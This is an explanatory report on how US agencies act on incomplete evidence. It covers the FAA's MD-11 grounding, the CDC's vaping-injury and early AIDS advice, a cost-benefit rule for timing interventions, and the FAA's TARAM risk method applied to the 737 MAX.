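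The original order covered 109 US-registered airplanes, and the extension brought the total to 167. The immediate disruption was smaller than these totals suggest because many of the airplanes were not flying. Air Cargo News cited data showing that 57 MD-11 freighters were flying on November 5 and 51 were in storage. When the FAA extended the order, ch-aviation counted seven active DC-10s in the United States, including four that belonged to 10 Tanker Air Carrier, which fights wildfires.

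The FAA did not estimate the cost of compliance, writing that it had no definitive data. Nobody had yet worked out what the repair would be, so such data could hardly have existed. The FAA was also exempt from analyzing the effect on small businesses because it had found good cause to skip prior public comment.

### What investigators learned later

The back of each MD-11 engine pylon hangs from the wing by a bolt that passes through a ball-shaped steel bearing. Two metal loops, called lugs, hold the bearing in place. The bearing's outer ring, or race, is normally a single piece.

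In January 2026, the NTSB reported that the race on the crashed airplane had broken in two. Fatigue cracks, which grow a little each time a part is loaded, had started all the way around a groove on the inside of the ring and covered about 75% of the broken surface. The rest had broken because it could no longer carry the load.

This made the FAA's second finding much more convincing. Fatigue depends on design, use and age, which the other MD-11s shared with the one that crashed. The NTSB also disclosed that Boeing had written to operators in 2011 about four earlier failures of the same type of bearing, on three airplanes. Boeing concluded at the time that such a failure would not endanger a flight.

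Inspections provided more direct evidence after Boeing and the FAA had stopped the fleet from flying. UPS examined its 26 remaining MD-11s and found bearing races that had moved out of position on three of them (Lee, 2026, *Inspections found aft pylon mount bearing failures on 3 other UPS MD-11Fs*). Aviation Week described the three races as fractured.

The NTSB found ten earlier failures of these bearings, none of which had ended in a crash like the one in Louisville, so three more engines were not necessarily about to fall off. All three UPS airplanes had the same make of engine as the one that crashed, as did about 60% of the MD-11s then flying. Three cases are too few to show that MD-11s with the other make of engine were safe.

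The hearing on May 19 and 20, 2026, showed why nobody had grounded the airplanes earlier. Boeing had assumed that if one lug broke, the other would hold the engine on. In 2007, after mechanics found a broken bearing race and a cracked lug on another airline's MD-11, Boeing told the FAA the problem was "not a safety issue". In letters to airlines in 2008 and 2011, Boeing described the broken bearings but left out the damage to the lugs. UPS read both letters and decided it did not need to do anything.

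The FAA had also accepted Boeing's wider analysis of the structure. In 2014, it agreed to Boeing's request to delay the first advanced inspection of parts including the lugs from 19,900 flights to 29,260. The airplane with the cracked lug in 2007 had made only 6,058 flights.

Reports of the failures were also scattered. Airlines and others had reported seven of the ten earlier cases to Boeing and four to the FAA, including two reported to both. One case, on a FedEx airplane in December 2022, was reported to neither. Boeing and FAA officials acknowledged at the hearing that they had misunderstood the risk, according to *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed* (Funk, 2026).

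The FAA could have ordered better inspections before the November 4 crash if it had recognized that a broken bearing could bring down an airplane. The wreckage then showed that both lugs could break.

### Stopping flights first and choosing the inspection later

The FAA banned flights until each airplane had been inspected and repaired "using a method approved by" one of its managers. It did not name a part, describe an inspection or set a deadline for approving a method. Until it approved one, airlines could comply only by keeping their airplanes on the ground.

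The FAA could ground the MD-11 within days because it only had to judge that another one might lose an engine. To specify an inspection in the order, it would have had to know where mechanics should look and what they should look for. Broderick (2025) pointed out in *MD-11 Fleet Grounded While UPS Probe Continues* that the grounding gave investigators time to identify plausible problems with no risk of a repeat accident.

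The FAA also avoided ordering the wrong inspection. Boeing's maintenance manual already included a check for whether the bearing race was sticking out beyond the lugs. In the earlier failures, the race had moved only after it had broken all the way around, so a mechanic using this check could have passed an airplane with deep cracks. If the FAA had felt obliged to specify an inspection on November 8, it might well have chosen this one, and airlines could then have returned cracked airplanes to service with official approval.

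A third advantage was that, once the repair was ready, the FAA could approve it under the existing order, without issuing a new rule or going through the slower process of canceling the order. "After extensive review, the FAA approved Boeing's protocol," the agency said on May 11, 2026, according to Transport Topics' *FAA Ends MD-11 Grounding After Boeing Review*. The protocol requires airlines to install new bearings and inspect the mounts more often.

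The open-ended approach also left owners with no way of knowing how long the grounding would last, and the FAA had no deadline for telling them. When an agency already knows the remedy, it can be much more specific. In an emergency AD published in February 2026, the FAA told helicopter owners to replace certain main rotor bearings and report back afterward, according to ARSA (2026), a trade association for repair companies. Those owners could start work as soon as they had the parts.

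Public comment on the MD-11 order was also of limited use. The comment period on the extended order closed on January 8, six days before the NTSB published its findings about the bearing. People could object to the grounding but could say little about the repair, because the FAA had not yet chosen one.

The FAA relied heavily on Boeing to design that repair, even though Boeing's earlier analysis of the same parts had been wrong. Under the order, the FAA could also authorize certain Boeing staff to approve alternative repairs on its behalf. The agency may have had little choice, since the manufacturer knows the design best. But the main protection against a second mistake was review by the FAA, which had accepted Boeing's reasoning before.

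### Six months on the ground

FedEx flew two MD-11s commercially in May, from Memphis to Los Angeles and Miami, Kulisch reported in *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service*. Before returning the rest of its 29 MD-11s to service, FedEx planned to remove their pylons wherever the airplanes were parked, ship the pylons to Memphis or Indianapolis for new bearings, and give its pilots refresher training. The FAA's order had barred ferry flights to repair shops without special approval, which may be why FedEx planned to ship the pylons instead of flying the airplanes in.

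UPS never resumed MD-11 flights. Its chief executive said in January that the company was speeding up its plans to retire the fleet and would replace the airplanes with Boeing 767s, according to *NTSB hearing will probe cause of fiery UPS jet crash* (Rose, 2026). UPS made that decision months before the FAA approved a repair. A quicker approval might have changed the decision, though UPS already intended to retire the airplanes eventually.

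Jeff Guzzetti, a former crash investigator for both the NTSB and the FAA, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that he was surprised by how long the return to service had taken, given how quickly the NTSB had identified the likely problem, and that he was confident the repair would work. Boeing had been recommending a bearing without the groove since 2008, which supports his view that the return was slow. But a new bearing does not mend a lug that the old one has already damaged, and the FAA had to decide how often mechanics should look for such damage. Neither the FAA nor Boeing has said publicly how much of the six months went into engineering and how much into review.

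In a letter to the FAA on April 24, Morgan McGarvey, the congressman who represents Louisville, urged the agency to ground the MD-11 permanently through another emergency AD (McGarvey, 2026). His distrust was understandable, because Boeing and the FAA had both misjudged the danger for years and the airplanes were old.

The FAA would have had difficulty doing what he asked, though. A directive has to address an unsafe condition. If a new bearing and more frequent inspections remove that condition, the FAA would need another one to justify a permanent ban. It would also have struggled to show good cause for using the emergency process, because the MD-11s were already on the ground in April and nobody would have been in danger while the public commented on a proposal. The FAA could have proposed a permanent ban through the ordinary process, with evidence that the repair was inadequate.

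That evidence may still emerge, because the NTSB's investigation was still under way on November 30, 2026, according to The Louisville Focal's *Judge Orders Boeing and Other Defendants to Release Withheld Documents* (2026). In closing remarks at the May hearing, the board's chair said she hoped to have answers by May 2027 (NTSB, 2026). If the board concludes that the lugs can fail even with the new bearings, the FAA can supersede its order again and ground the airplanes it has allowed to fly again.

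## How does the CDC advise the public about an illness it cannot yet explain?

The CDC publishes what it knows so far, recommends precautions, and revises both as new patients and test results come in. During the 2019 outbreak of lung injuries among people who vaped, it first suggested that anyone worried about the illness consider avoiding all e-cigarettes. Within five months, it had narrowed its main warning to products containing tetrahydrocannabinol (THC), the main intoxicating compound in cannabis. Unlike the FAA when it grounded the MD-11, the CDC could not take the suspect products out of use while it looked for the cause.

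### How the advice reaches doctors

The CDC's main channel for urgent news is the Health Alert Network, which sends messages to health departments, laboratories and clinicians. The messages reach more than one million recipients, directly or indirectly, according to the CDC's *Health Alert Network (HAN)* page. A health alert, the most serious kind, calls for immediate action or attention. A health advisory also recommends action, but not necessarily at once, according to *HAN Message Types*, an older CDC page. The CDC sent its August 2019 warning about vaping as an advisory.

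The CDC also reaches doctors through its Clinician Outreach and Communication Activity, which sends emails and holds online briefings. It publishes longer guidance in its journal, the *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report*. If the guidance can't wait for the weekly issue, the CDC posts it online as an early release.

The CDC calls the information it sends over its Health Alert Network "cleared," meaning that officials have approved it for release. Unlike at the NTSB, no board votes on the information, and the CDC doesn't have to invite public comment first, as the FAA does for most rules. The CDC can still consult outside experts. On October 2, 2019, it discussed the vaping injuries with nine lung and intensive care specialists chosen by medical societies, and it published revised guidance nine days later (Siegel, Jatlaoui and colleagues, 2019, *Interim Guidance for Health Care Providers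 Evaluating and Caring for Patients*).

The CDC's guidance is not binding, because the agency has little legal power over the people it addresses. It can quarantine some travelers, but states license doctors, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates e-cigarettes. Even the case reports that the CDC relied on in 2019 were voluntary, and some states used their own forms, according to Moritz, Zapata and colleagues (2019) in *Characteristics of Patients in a National Outbreak of E-cigarette, or Vaping*.

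Non-binding advice also suits a disease that doctors are still learning to treat. Many of the vaping patients improved on steroids, but steroids can make some infections worse, so the CDC left the choice to doctors. It initially recommended a follow-up visit within one to two weeks of discharge, but in December 2019, after studying patients who had died after leaving the hospital, it shortened this to 48 hours, according to CDC's *New Cases in Outbreak of E-cigarette, or Vaping, Product Use-Associated Lung Injury*.

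### Deciding who counts as a case

A case definition sets the criteria for counting a patient as part of an outbreak. Without one, investigators can't add up reports from different hospitals or tell whether the outbreak is growing. In August 2019, Wisconsin's health department wrote its own case definition. By August 14, it had confirmed 15 of the 30 cases reported to it and was still investigating the others. Illinois had 24 possible cases and had ruled out two. These figures come from the CDC's first message to clinicians, which *Vaping-associated Pulmonary Illness* (Bennett, 2019) passed on to doctors in Maine.

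The CDC and the states had a national case definition by August 30. A case was confirmed if the patient had vaped in the 90 days before symptoms began, had abnormal lung images, had tested negative for infection, and had no other plausible diagnosis. A case was probable if doctors had found an infection or had not done all the tests, but believed that infection was not the only cause.

Including probable cases nearly doubled the outbreak's case count. Of the 2,668 hospitalized patients counted by January 14, 2020, 1,401 were confirmed cases and 1,267 were probable (Krishnasamy, Hallowell and colleagues, 2020, *Characteristics of a Nationwide Outbreak of E-cigarette, or Vaping, Product Use–Associated*). A broad case definition misses fewer real cases but includes more patients who have a different illness.

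Because the case definition required vaping, the fact that every patient had vaped was not by itself evidence that vaping had caused the illness. Better evidence came from emergency departments, where visits that mentioned vaping rose sharply from mid-August and peaked in the week of September 8. But the rise may partly reflect publicity, since people who had heard about the outbreak were more likely to mention vaping.

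The case definition did not require patients to have used THC, so investigators could learn whether people who vaped only nicotine were getting sick too. But a nicotine user with an unrelated lung disease could also be counted as a case, making nicotine look like a possible cause.

In November, the CDC stopped collecting national data on patients who had not been hospitalized, because flu season was starting and doctors would have struggled to tell mild vaping injuries from ordinary infections. Chatham-Stephens, Roguski and colleagues (2019), in *Characteristics of Hospitalized and Nonhospitalized Patients in a Nationwide Outbreak of E-cigarette*, found that only 110 of 2,016 patients had not been hospitalized, and only 13 of those were confirmed cases. The 110 were about as likely as hospitalized patients to report using THC (84% versus 83%), so the CDC probably lost little information about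 the cause. But its later totals are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

### Warning people before the cause was known

The CDC revised its advice to the public several times in five months.

| Date | What the CDC knew | What it advised the public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 16, 2019 | 30 reported cases in Wisconsin and 24 possible ones in Illinois, with a few other states also reporting some | Nothing yet. The message was for clinicians |
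| August 30 | 215 possible cases in 25 states, and one death | Consider refraining from e-cigarettes if you are concerned |
| September 6 | The same count, with a chemical as the suspected cause | Consider not using e-cigarettes |
| October 11 | 1,299 cases and 26 deaths, mostly linked to THC | Do not use THC products. Consider refraining from nicotine products |
| November 19 | 2,172 cases and 42 deaths, with vitamin E acetate in all 29 lung samples tested | Do not use THC products. Consider refraining from all vaping products |
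| January 17, 2020 | 2,668 hospitalized patients, and a strong link to vitamin E acetate | Do not use THC products or add vitamin E acetate to any product |

In its August 16 message, the CDC mainly asked doctors to question patients about vaping and drug use, report unexplained cases, and find out whether any of the product was left for testing. Many of the Wisconsin patients had acknowledged using THC, but investigators had not conclusively linked any product to the illness.

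Two weeks later, in the advisory *Severe Pulmonary Disease Associated with Using E-Cigarette Products* (2019), the CDC made its first suggestion to the public, a very mild one qualified by the words "if you are concerned." On September 6 it dropped those words and addressed everyone. In *Severe Pulmonary Disease Associated with Electronic-Cigarette–Product Use*, Schier, Meiman and colleagues (2019) explained that they suspected a chemical because there was no consistent evidence of infection. Most patients reported vaping THC, but some reported only nicotine, and no single product or ingredient appeared in every case.

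That guidance still used the count from August 27. A CDC notice reposted by Deltaplex News listed more than 450 possible cases in 33 states by September 6. Interim guidance can be out of date the day it appears, so it helps that the CDC dates its figures.

From August 30, the CDC told people not to buy vaping products off the street or add anything to them, whatever the investigation found. This advice turned out to be the most useful part of the warning, because investigators later linked most cases to THC products from friends, dealers and other informal sources.

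Around the end of September, the CDC began to single out THC, but only asked people to consider avoiding it. *Characteristics of a Multistate Outbreak of Lung Injury Associated with E-cigarette Use* includes this advice. By October 11, the CDC was telling people not to use THC products and suggesting that they consider avoiding nicotine products too. Among 573 patients with information on what they had vaped, 76% reported using THC and 13% reported using only nicotine. Because of the 13%, and because many other patients had used both, the CDC could not rule out nicotine products.

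Later that month, Moritz and colleagues had data on 867 patients, of whom 86% reported using THC and 11% reported using only nicotine. The advice stayed much the same in November, when Jatlaoui, Wiltz and colleagues (2019), in *Interim Guidance for Health Care Providers for Managing Patients with Suspected*, argued that while the cause was unknown, the only sure way to avoid the risk was to refrain from using all vaping products.

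### How vitamin E acetate became the main suspect

Vitamin E acetate is an oily chemical used in skin creams and dietary supplements. Illicit sellers diluted THC oil with it because the two are about equally thick. On September 5, the day before the CDC issued its interim guidance, newspapers reported that New York State suspected vitamin E. That month, the state's laboratory reported that each of 34 patients who had vaped THC had used at least one product containing vitamin E acetate. But many had used several products, and finding the chemical in a cartridge did not show that it had reached anyone's lungs.

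The CDC tested lung fluid, which doctors collect by rinsing part of the lung and drawing the liquid back out. In *Evaluation of Bronchoalveolar Lavage Fluid from Patients in an Outbreak of E-cigarette*, Blount, Karwowski and colleagues (2019) found vitamin E acetate in all 29 samples, which came from patients in ten states. They had no comparison group, so they could not tell how often the chemical occurs in healthy lungs.

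In December, Blount, Karwowski and colleagues reported in *Vitamin E Acetate in Bronchoalveolar-Lavage Fluid Associated with EVALI* that they had found vitamin E acetate in lung fluid from 48 of 51 patients and none of 99 healthy people. EVALI is the CDC's name for the illness, short for "e-cigarette, or vaping, product use-associated lung injury". The three patients without vitamin E acetate were all probable cases, and other diagnoses could reasonably have explained their injuries.

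The comparison was weaker than it first appears. Of the 99 healthy people, 52 neither smoked nor vaped, 29 smoked cigarettes, and 18 vaped only nicotine. A better comparison group would have been people who vaped similar THC products and stayed well. Researchers had also collected 90 of the 99 samples before 2019, and vitamin E acetate was probably much less common in illicit products then. The study showed that the chemical is not normally found in people's lungs, but it could not rule out another ingredient in the same THC cartridges as the cause of the illness.

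In Minnesota, tests found vitamin E acetate in none of 10 products that police had seized in 2018, but in all 20 THC products seized in September 2019. This fits the timing of the outbreak, though more products from before 2019 needed testing, according to *Characteristics of E-cigarette, or Vaping, Products Used by Patients with Associated Lung*. By mid-December, New York's laboratory had found the chemical in 101 of 147 THC fluids from patients, according to *Analysis of Cannabinoid-Containing Fluids in Illicit Vaping Cartridges Recovered from Pulmonary Injury*. The FDA found no vitamin E acetate in 197 nicotine products linked to cases.

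Blount and colleagues also considered whether vitamin E acetate might just be a marker for another toxicant. That toxicant would have had to accompany it in patients' lungs, be in use across the country, and have become more common in THC products in 2019, and they could not identify one. They still concluded only that vitamin E acetate "may play a role", because nobody had yet shown that inhaling it alone causes the injury.

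On January 17, 2020, four weeks after that study appeared, the CDC dropped its general suggestion to refrain from vaping but kept its advice against THC products. It also still advised young people, pregnant women and adults who did not use tobacco not to use any e-cigarettes, as it had before the outbreak.

By then, the outbreak was declining. Hospital admissions had peaked at 215 in the week of September 15, soon after the first public warnings. Krishnasamy and colleagues thought that the warnings, the removal of vitamin E acetate from products and police action against sellers might all have contributed to the decline, but they could not separate their effects. The CDC stopped collecting cases in February 2020, after 2,807 hospitalizations or deaths, including 68 confirmed deaths, according to the case report *EVALI*.

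### Did the warnings mislead people about nicotine?

Some tobacco researchers and the vaping industry argued that the CDC had frightened people away from the wrong products. Nicotine e-cigarettes had been on sale for years without causing similar injuries, so a sudden outbreak pointed to something new. Smokers who had switched to nicotine vaping might go back to cigarettes, which are known to kill, and people vaping illicit THC might hear only that all vaping was somewhat risky.

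The CDC's August 30 and September 6 documents told smokers who were trying to quit to use proven treatments, but did not warn people who had already switched to e-cigarettes against returning to smoking. The CDC had added that warning by October 11.

The advice also lost its hedging as others repeated it. The CDC had suggested that people "consider" not using e-cigarettes. In January 2020, Tobacco Reporter's *Advisory narrowed* (2020) and a convenience store trade group's *Government Edits Broad Vape Warning* (2020) both reported that the CDC had told people in September to stop using vaping products. If trade publications that followed the subject missed the difference, many other people probably did too.

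Surveys taken before and after the warnings could show whether fear of nicotine vaping grew. But it would be hard to tell how much of any increase came from the CDC's wording, because people were also seeing frightening news coverage and campaigns against teenage vaping.

The CDC's main defense was that some patients said they had vaped only nicotine. In January 2020, these patients still made up 14% of those with data on substance use. Krishnasamy and colleagues gave three possible explanations: the patients had not reported THC use or did not know what they had inhaled, they had some other illness, or something in nicotine products had hurt them. The December study provided evidence for the first explanation, since 9 of 11 patients who reported no THC vaping had traces of THC in their lung fluid. But of 121 patients interviewed in Illinois, nine had no sign of THC use.

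The September warning seems reasonable, because a broad suggestion was a small burden for most people and the CDC could not yet say which products were dangerous. By late November, the case for repeating it was weaker. The CDC had found vitamin E acetate in every lung sample it had tested, and three of the patients sampled had traces of THC despite denying that they used it. The CDC could have kept investigating nicotine while telling people much more plainly that THC products were the main danger. When it later narrowed the advice, Brian King, a senior CDC scientist on the outbreak, attributed the change to "the best available scientific evidence", according to Tobacco Reporter.

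### Advice on AIDS before HIV

The CDC gave useful advice about AIDS before its cause was known. On March 4, 1983, it published recommendations for preventing the disease that several federal health agencies had prepared together. Doctors had reported more than 1,200 cases to the CDC since June 1981, and more than 450 of the patients had died. French scientists reported isolating the virus now called HIV in May 1983, and researchers established it as the cause of AIDS in 1984.

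The agencies could still work out how the disease probably spread, because it was appearing among sexual partners, people who injected drugs, and people with hemophilia, who relied on products made from donated blood. They therefore advised people to avoid sexual contact with anyone known or suspected to have AIDS, and asked members of high-risk groups not to donate blood or plasma for the time being. This advice held up because it depended on the route of infection, which the agencies had already inferred from the pattern of cases.

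However, the agencies defined some of those groups too broadly. They included all Haitian immigrants, regardless of individual risk, and Haitians in the United States faced discrimination as a result. The CDC removed Haitian immigrants from its list in 1985.

### The channels in 2026

The CDC still uses the Health Alert Network, but less often. It sent six messages in 2025, according to Connecticut Public's *A drop in CDC health alerts leaves doctors 'flying blind'* (2026). The vaping advisory of August 2019 was number 421, and CDC's *Ongoing Measles Transmission in the United States* (2026), dated December 4, is number 534. If the numbering is consecutive, the CDC sent an average of about 16 messages a year over that period. Number 532, dated August 11, concerned severe mosquito- and tick-borne infections in patients taking certain immune-suppressing drugs. The CDC appears to have sent only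 one message between that one and the measles advisory.

A low number of alerts does not prove that the CDC is withholding warnings, since the number of emergencies varies and doctors may ignore alerts that come too often. It is more worrying that, as of early February 2026, the CDC had sent no message about measles since March 2025, despite a large outbreak in South Carolina, and none about that winter's severe flu season. The agency was also publishing fewer reports in its weekly journal. A spokesman for the health department, which oversees the CDC, called claims that the agency had pulled back "false".

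By the time of the December advisory, the United States had recorded nearly 7,000 measles cases in 2026, the most in 35 years, according to Contagion Live's *CDC Issues Measles Health Advisory as US Cases, Hospitalizations, and Deaths Continue* (2026). The country had also lost its measles elimination status.

The CDC has fewer people to investigate the next unexplained illness. A union-backed analysis found that it had lost about 30% of its staff, CBS News reported in *CDC staffing drops 30% as layoffs, retirements and resignations reshape agency*. In October 2026, the union said the CDC still lagged behind other health agencies in hiring (*CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts*, ABC News, 2026). In a staff survey, 99% of respondents thought the cuts and a lack of leadership had left the agency unprepared for an emergency (*95% of CDC workers say Americans will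 die because of federal cuts*, CIDRAP). The most worried employees may have been the most likely to respond.

Others are trying to fill the gap. Groups of states have begun working together on public health, and Johns Hopkins University epidemiologist Caitlin Rivers has started a newsletter for clinicians. These efforts can spread warnings, but in 2019 the CDC also sent investigators to Illinois and Wisconsin, combined case reports from every state, and developed new tests for lung fluid.

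## How much evidence is enough to act?

An agency has enough evidence to act when the harm it can expect to prevent is greater than the burden the measure would impose. This can be true even if the suspected danger probably isn't real, as long as the danger would be serious and the burden fairly small.

The FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive for the Boeing 737 MAX only nine days after the first of two crashes that together killed 346 people. The directive let the aircraft keep flying and relied on pilots to handle the failure. In December 2018, before the second crash, the FAA assessed the MAX using its own method for calculating risk to airliners.

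### A simple rule

An agency deciding whether to wait for more evidence can use this rule:

Act now if (harm expected during the wait) × (share the measure would prevent) > (cost of the measure during the wait).

The wait is the time until the agency expects to be able to settle the matter. The expected harm during the wait is the probability that the hazard is real, multiplied by the number of accidents it would cause in that time and the loss from each. The share of this harm prevented is 1 for a complete grounding and lower for a warning, which some people will miss or misunderstand. The cost includes both money and any new danger the measure creates. Harm and cost must be in the same unit, so the agency has to put a value on lives.

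The numbers in this example are invented. After a crash, investigators think there is a 20% chance that other aircraft of the same type have the same defect. If they do, one will crash every 50 weeks on average, at a loss of $2 billion. The investigators need ten more weeks. The expected loss over those weeks is 0.2 × 10/50 × $2 billion, or $80 million. Grounding the fleet would prevent all of it and cost $5 million a week, or $50 million. The regulator should therefore ground the fleet, even though the other aircraft are probably sound. Grounding would break even if the chance of a shared defect were 12.5%.

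The rule compares a measure only with doing nothing, so the regulator should also compare measures with each other. Suppose an inspection costs $5 million in total. If it prevents 60% of the harm, it saves $48 million, for a net benefit of $43 million, compared with $30 million for grounding. If it prevents only 30%, grounding is better. A regulator that assesses the hazard correctly can therefore still choose the wrong measure if it misjudges how well a measure works.

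Now suppose a laboratory test will show conclusively, after two weeks, whether the other aircraft have the defect. The table gives the net benefit of three plans. Its last column also includes a one-off, unrecoverable cost of $40 million once a grounding begins, for example because airlines retire the aircraft.

| Plan | Net benefit if the grounding is fully reversible | Net benefit with a lasting cost of $40 million |
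| --- | --- | --- |
| Ground for all ten weeks, whatever the test shows | $30 million | −$10 million |
| Ground now, and lift the order if the test clears the fleet | $62 million | $22 million |
| Wait for the test, and ground only if it confirms the defect | $56 million | $48 million |

If the grounding is reversible, the regulator does best to impose it immediately and revise the decision if the test result warrants it. If the grounding would do lasting damage, the regulator does better to wait two weeks for the result. The test is valuable in both cases because its result arrives soon and could change the decision, and it would be much less valuable if it took nine weeks.

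In the first days after an accident, the probability of a shared defect may be little more than a guess. The rule is still useful because it shows which guesses the decision depends on. It gives equal weight to a dollar lost by an airline and a dollar's worth of risk to passengers, but a regulator might reasonably give more weight to the passengers, who didn't choose the risk.

### How the FAA calculates risk

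The FAA assesses risk in airliners and business jets with the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). Before it published a TARAM handbook in 2011, the agency relied mostly on engineering judgment, according to its draft policy statement *Risk Assessment Methodology for Transport Category Airplanes*.

When the FAA learns of a possible danger, its engineers first make a quick assessment without formal calculations. If they find an unsafe condition that is urgent, the agency acts and completes the analysis later, as the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) explains. If the condition can wait, the engineers calculate the risk first. A Corrective Action Review Board of FAA specialists then decides whether to require action.

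A draft revision of the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* gives this formula for the number of deaths to expect across a fleet:

Fleet risk = F × U × N × T × CP × FIR × EO

| Input | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Frequency (F) | How often the failure occurs, for example per flight hour |
| Utilization (U) | Hours each airplane flies per day |
| Number of airplanes (N) | Airplanes that could have the failure |
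| Time (T) | Days over which engineers calculate the risk |
| Conditional probability (CP) | The chance that the failure leads to an unsafe outcome, such as a crash |
| Fatal injury ratio (FIR) | The share of people on board who die in such an outcome, on average |
| Exposed occupants (EO) | The average number of seats, including the crew's |

The first four inputs give the expected number of failures, the fifth turns failures into crashes, and the last two turn crashes into deaths. Suppose a part fails once per million flight hours, and 100 airplanes fly eight hours a day for ten years. That is 2.92 million hours, so about three failures. If 1% of failures cause a crash, and half of the 160 people on board die in such a crash, the expected number of deaths is about 2.3. (These numbers are invented too.)

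Engineers also calculate individual risk, the chance per flight hour that a person on board will die, as F × CP × FIR. A small fleet may have a low total risk because it doesn't fly much, even though each passenger on it is in considerable danger.

Engineers use a different calculation for fatigue cracks, like those in the MD-11, because older parts are more likely to fail. They replace the first four inputs with the number of airplanes they expect to develop the defect, multiplied by the chance that nobody finds it in time. They usually forecast the defects with a Weibull distribution, in which the share of parts that have failed by age t is 1 − exp(−(t/η)^β). Here η is the age by which about 63% of parts have failed, and β sets how steeply failures increase with age. A β of 1 would mean that age makes no difference, and the FAA suggests a β of 4 for aluminum structures.

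The FAA can estimate the rate of a failure that hasn't happened yet. The draft handbook suggests dividing 0.693 by the fleet's total flight hours. At that rate, the fleet would have had a 50% chance of seeing no failures so far.

Engineers compare the results with guidelines. These are the draft's main levels for airplanes with at least 150 occupants.

| What the FAA is deciding | Measure of risk | Guideline |
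| --- | --- | --- |
| Is this a safety issue? | Expected deaths over the fleet's remaining life | More than 3 |
| Is this a safety issue? | Individual risk per flight hour | More than 1 in 10 million |
| How long can the fix take? | Expected deaths before airlines have made the fix | No more than 3, or 1 if the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic accident on a passenger flight |
| Should the airplanes carry passengers until then? | Individual risk per flight hour | Above 1 in 1 million, consider urgent action and keep passenger flights to a minimum. Above 1 in 100,000, no passenger flights |

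These guidelines do not bind the FAA, which gives its engineers no numerical threshold for grounding an aircraft. The National Academies agreed that it shouldn't set one, because the FAA's administrator needs discretion.

Unlike the simple rule, TARAM leaves the cost of the measure out of its formulas, so engineers can judge a danger without putting a price on a life or estimating an airline's losses. But a risk just below the guideline might still justify a very cheap precaution, and TARAM can't show that. Cost still enters indirectly, because under the draft staff should correct an unacceptable risk as soon as "reasonably practical", taking account of matters such as the supply of parts.

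### A single number with no margin of error

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, criticized the FAA for comparing the guidelines with only a point estimate, which is a single best figure with no range to show how wrong it might be. In the invented example above, the 2.3 expected deaths fall below the guideline of 3. If 2% of failures caused a crash instead of 1%, the result would be 4.7, which is above the guideline, but an official who saw only the first number would not know how easily the answer could change.

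Engineers using the FAA's Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) sometimes repeated the calculation with different inputs, but the agency's guidance hardly mentioned uncertainty. The National Academies also found that the FAA had only one TARAM expert left after the engineer who developed the method retired, and that its guidelines drew on accident data from 2002 to 2006.

In the draft handbook, the FAA recommends recalculating the risk with high and low values when an estimate rests on judgment, particularly if the uncertainty is large, the outcome is severe, or the result is above two-thirds of the guideline. Human reliability is one of the inputs it recommends varying. The draft also includes the limit of one expected death for preventing a second catastrophic accident. These changes address much of the criticism, but engineers would still compare their best estimate with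 the guideline, and the FAA advises against setting every uncertain input to its worst value at once. The draft is undated, and the FAA doesn't appear to have issued a final version.

AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* reported that the Transportation Department's inspector general, who audits the FAA, later found that the FAA had not changed its order on assessing risk after accidents in more than a decade and lacked measurable data on human performance. The FAA agreed to all seven of the inspector general's recommendations, the article said, and has since revised the order.

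### The 737 MAX order of November 2018

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. A faulty sensor indicated that the airplane's nose was too high, so software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down more than 20 times as the pilots tried to raise it. Most 737 MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of their manual with the FAA's approval.

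On November 7, the FAA issued its emergency AD, warning that bad sensor data could push the nose down. It told pilots to use an existing procedure for a "runaway stabilizer", a failure in which the horizontal tail surface moves without a command. The order listed nine signs that might accompany the problem but did not mention MCAS, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee.

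The FAA had named MCAS in a draft of the order and then removed it. Its administrator, Stephen Dickson, later said the agency thought an unfamiliar name might confuse pilots in an emergency, when they needed to recognize the runaway stabilizer rather than work out its cause. But Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the Air Force, told the committee that an MCAS failure looked significantly different from an ordinary runaway stabilizer, that the list of signs was too long to help pilots diagnose the problem, and that the FAA should have required training. Boeing described MCAS to airlines three days after the order, in a message that did not require training either.

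### What 15.4 crashes meant for 387 airplanes

On December 3, the FAA completed a TARAM analysis of the risk that remained with its order in place. The analysis predicted that if Boeing never fixed MCAS, an expected fleet of 4,800 airplanes would have 15.4 fatal accidents over its life, killing more than 2,900 people. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the committee, said similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted ten or fewer fatal accidents, according to Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019).

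The figure is a weaker case for grounding than it sounds, because most of those 4,800 airplanes did not exist yet. By March 2019, Boeing had delivered 387. If each airplane flies for 30 years and the danger is the same every year, the full 4,800 would fly for 144,000 airplane-years, with one crash for about every 9,350 of them. At that rate, the smaller fleet would have one crash about every 24 years, assuming all 387 were flying from December onward.

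On these assumptions, the FAA's prediction implied about a 1% chance that a MAX would crash between December 3 and March 10, and a chance of just under 3% by the end of July 2019, when the FAA expected Boeing to have fixed MCAS. The House committee used a fleet life of 30 years, while Marco Eagle reported 45. Both could be right if Boeing expected to build the MAX for another 15 years and each airplane flew for 30. Spreading the crashes over 45 years for each airplane would lower both probabilities by a third.

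A 3% chance, though small, was not clearly acceptable by the FAA's own standards. The analysis implied about 190 deaths per crash, so the expected number of deaths before the fix was about five, or a little over three with the 45-year figure. The 2011 handbook's guideline was three. The FAA may have made different assumptions about the fleet or the schedule, but it should have carefully checked the weakest input to a plan this close to the limit.

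According to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*, the inspector general found that an FAA analysis made between the two crashes had put the risk at 2.68 deaths per million flight hours, about 27 times the guideline of one per 10 million. If that risk also applied while Boeing worked on the fix, it was high enough for the FAA to consider urgent action and keep passenger flights to a minimum. But it is hard to reconcile with the prediction of 15.4 crashes, or about one per 28 million hours if each airplane flies 3,000 hours a year. The FAA analysis may have covered only the most dangerous flights, whose risk TARAM allows engineers to calculate separately.

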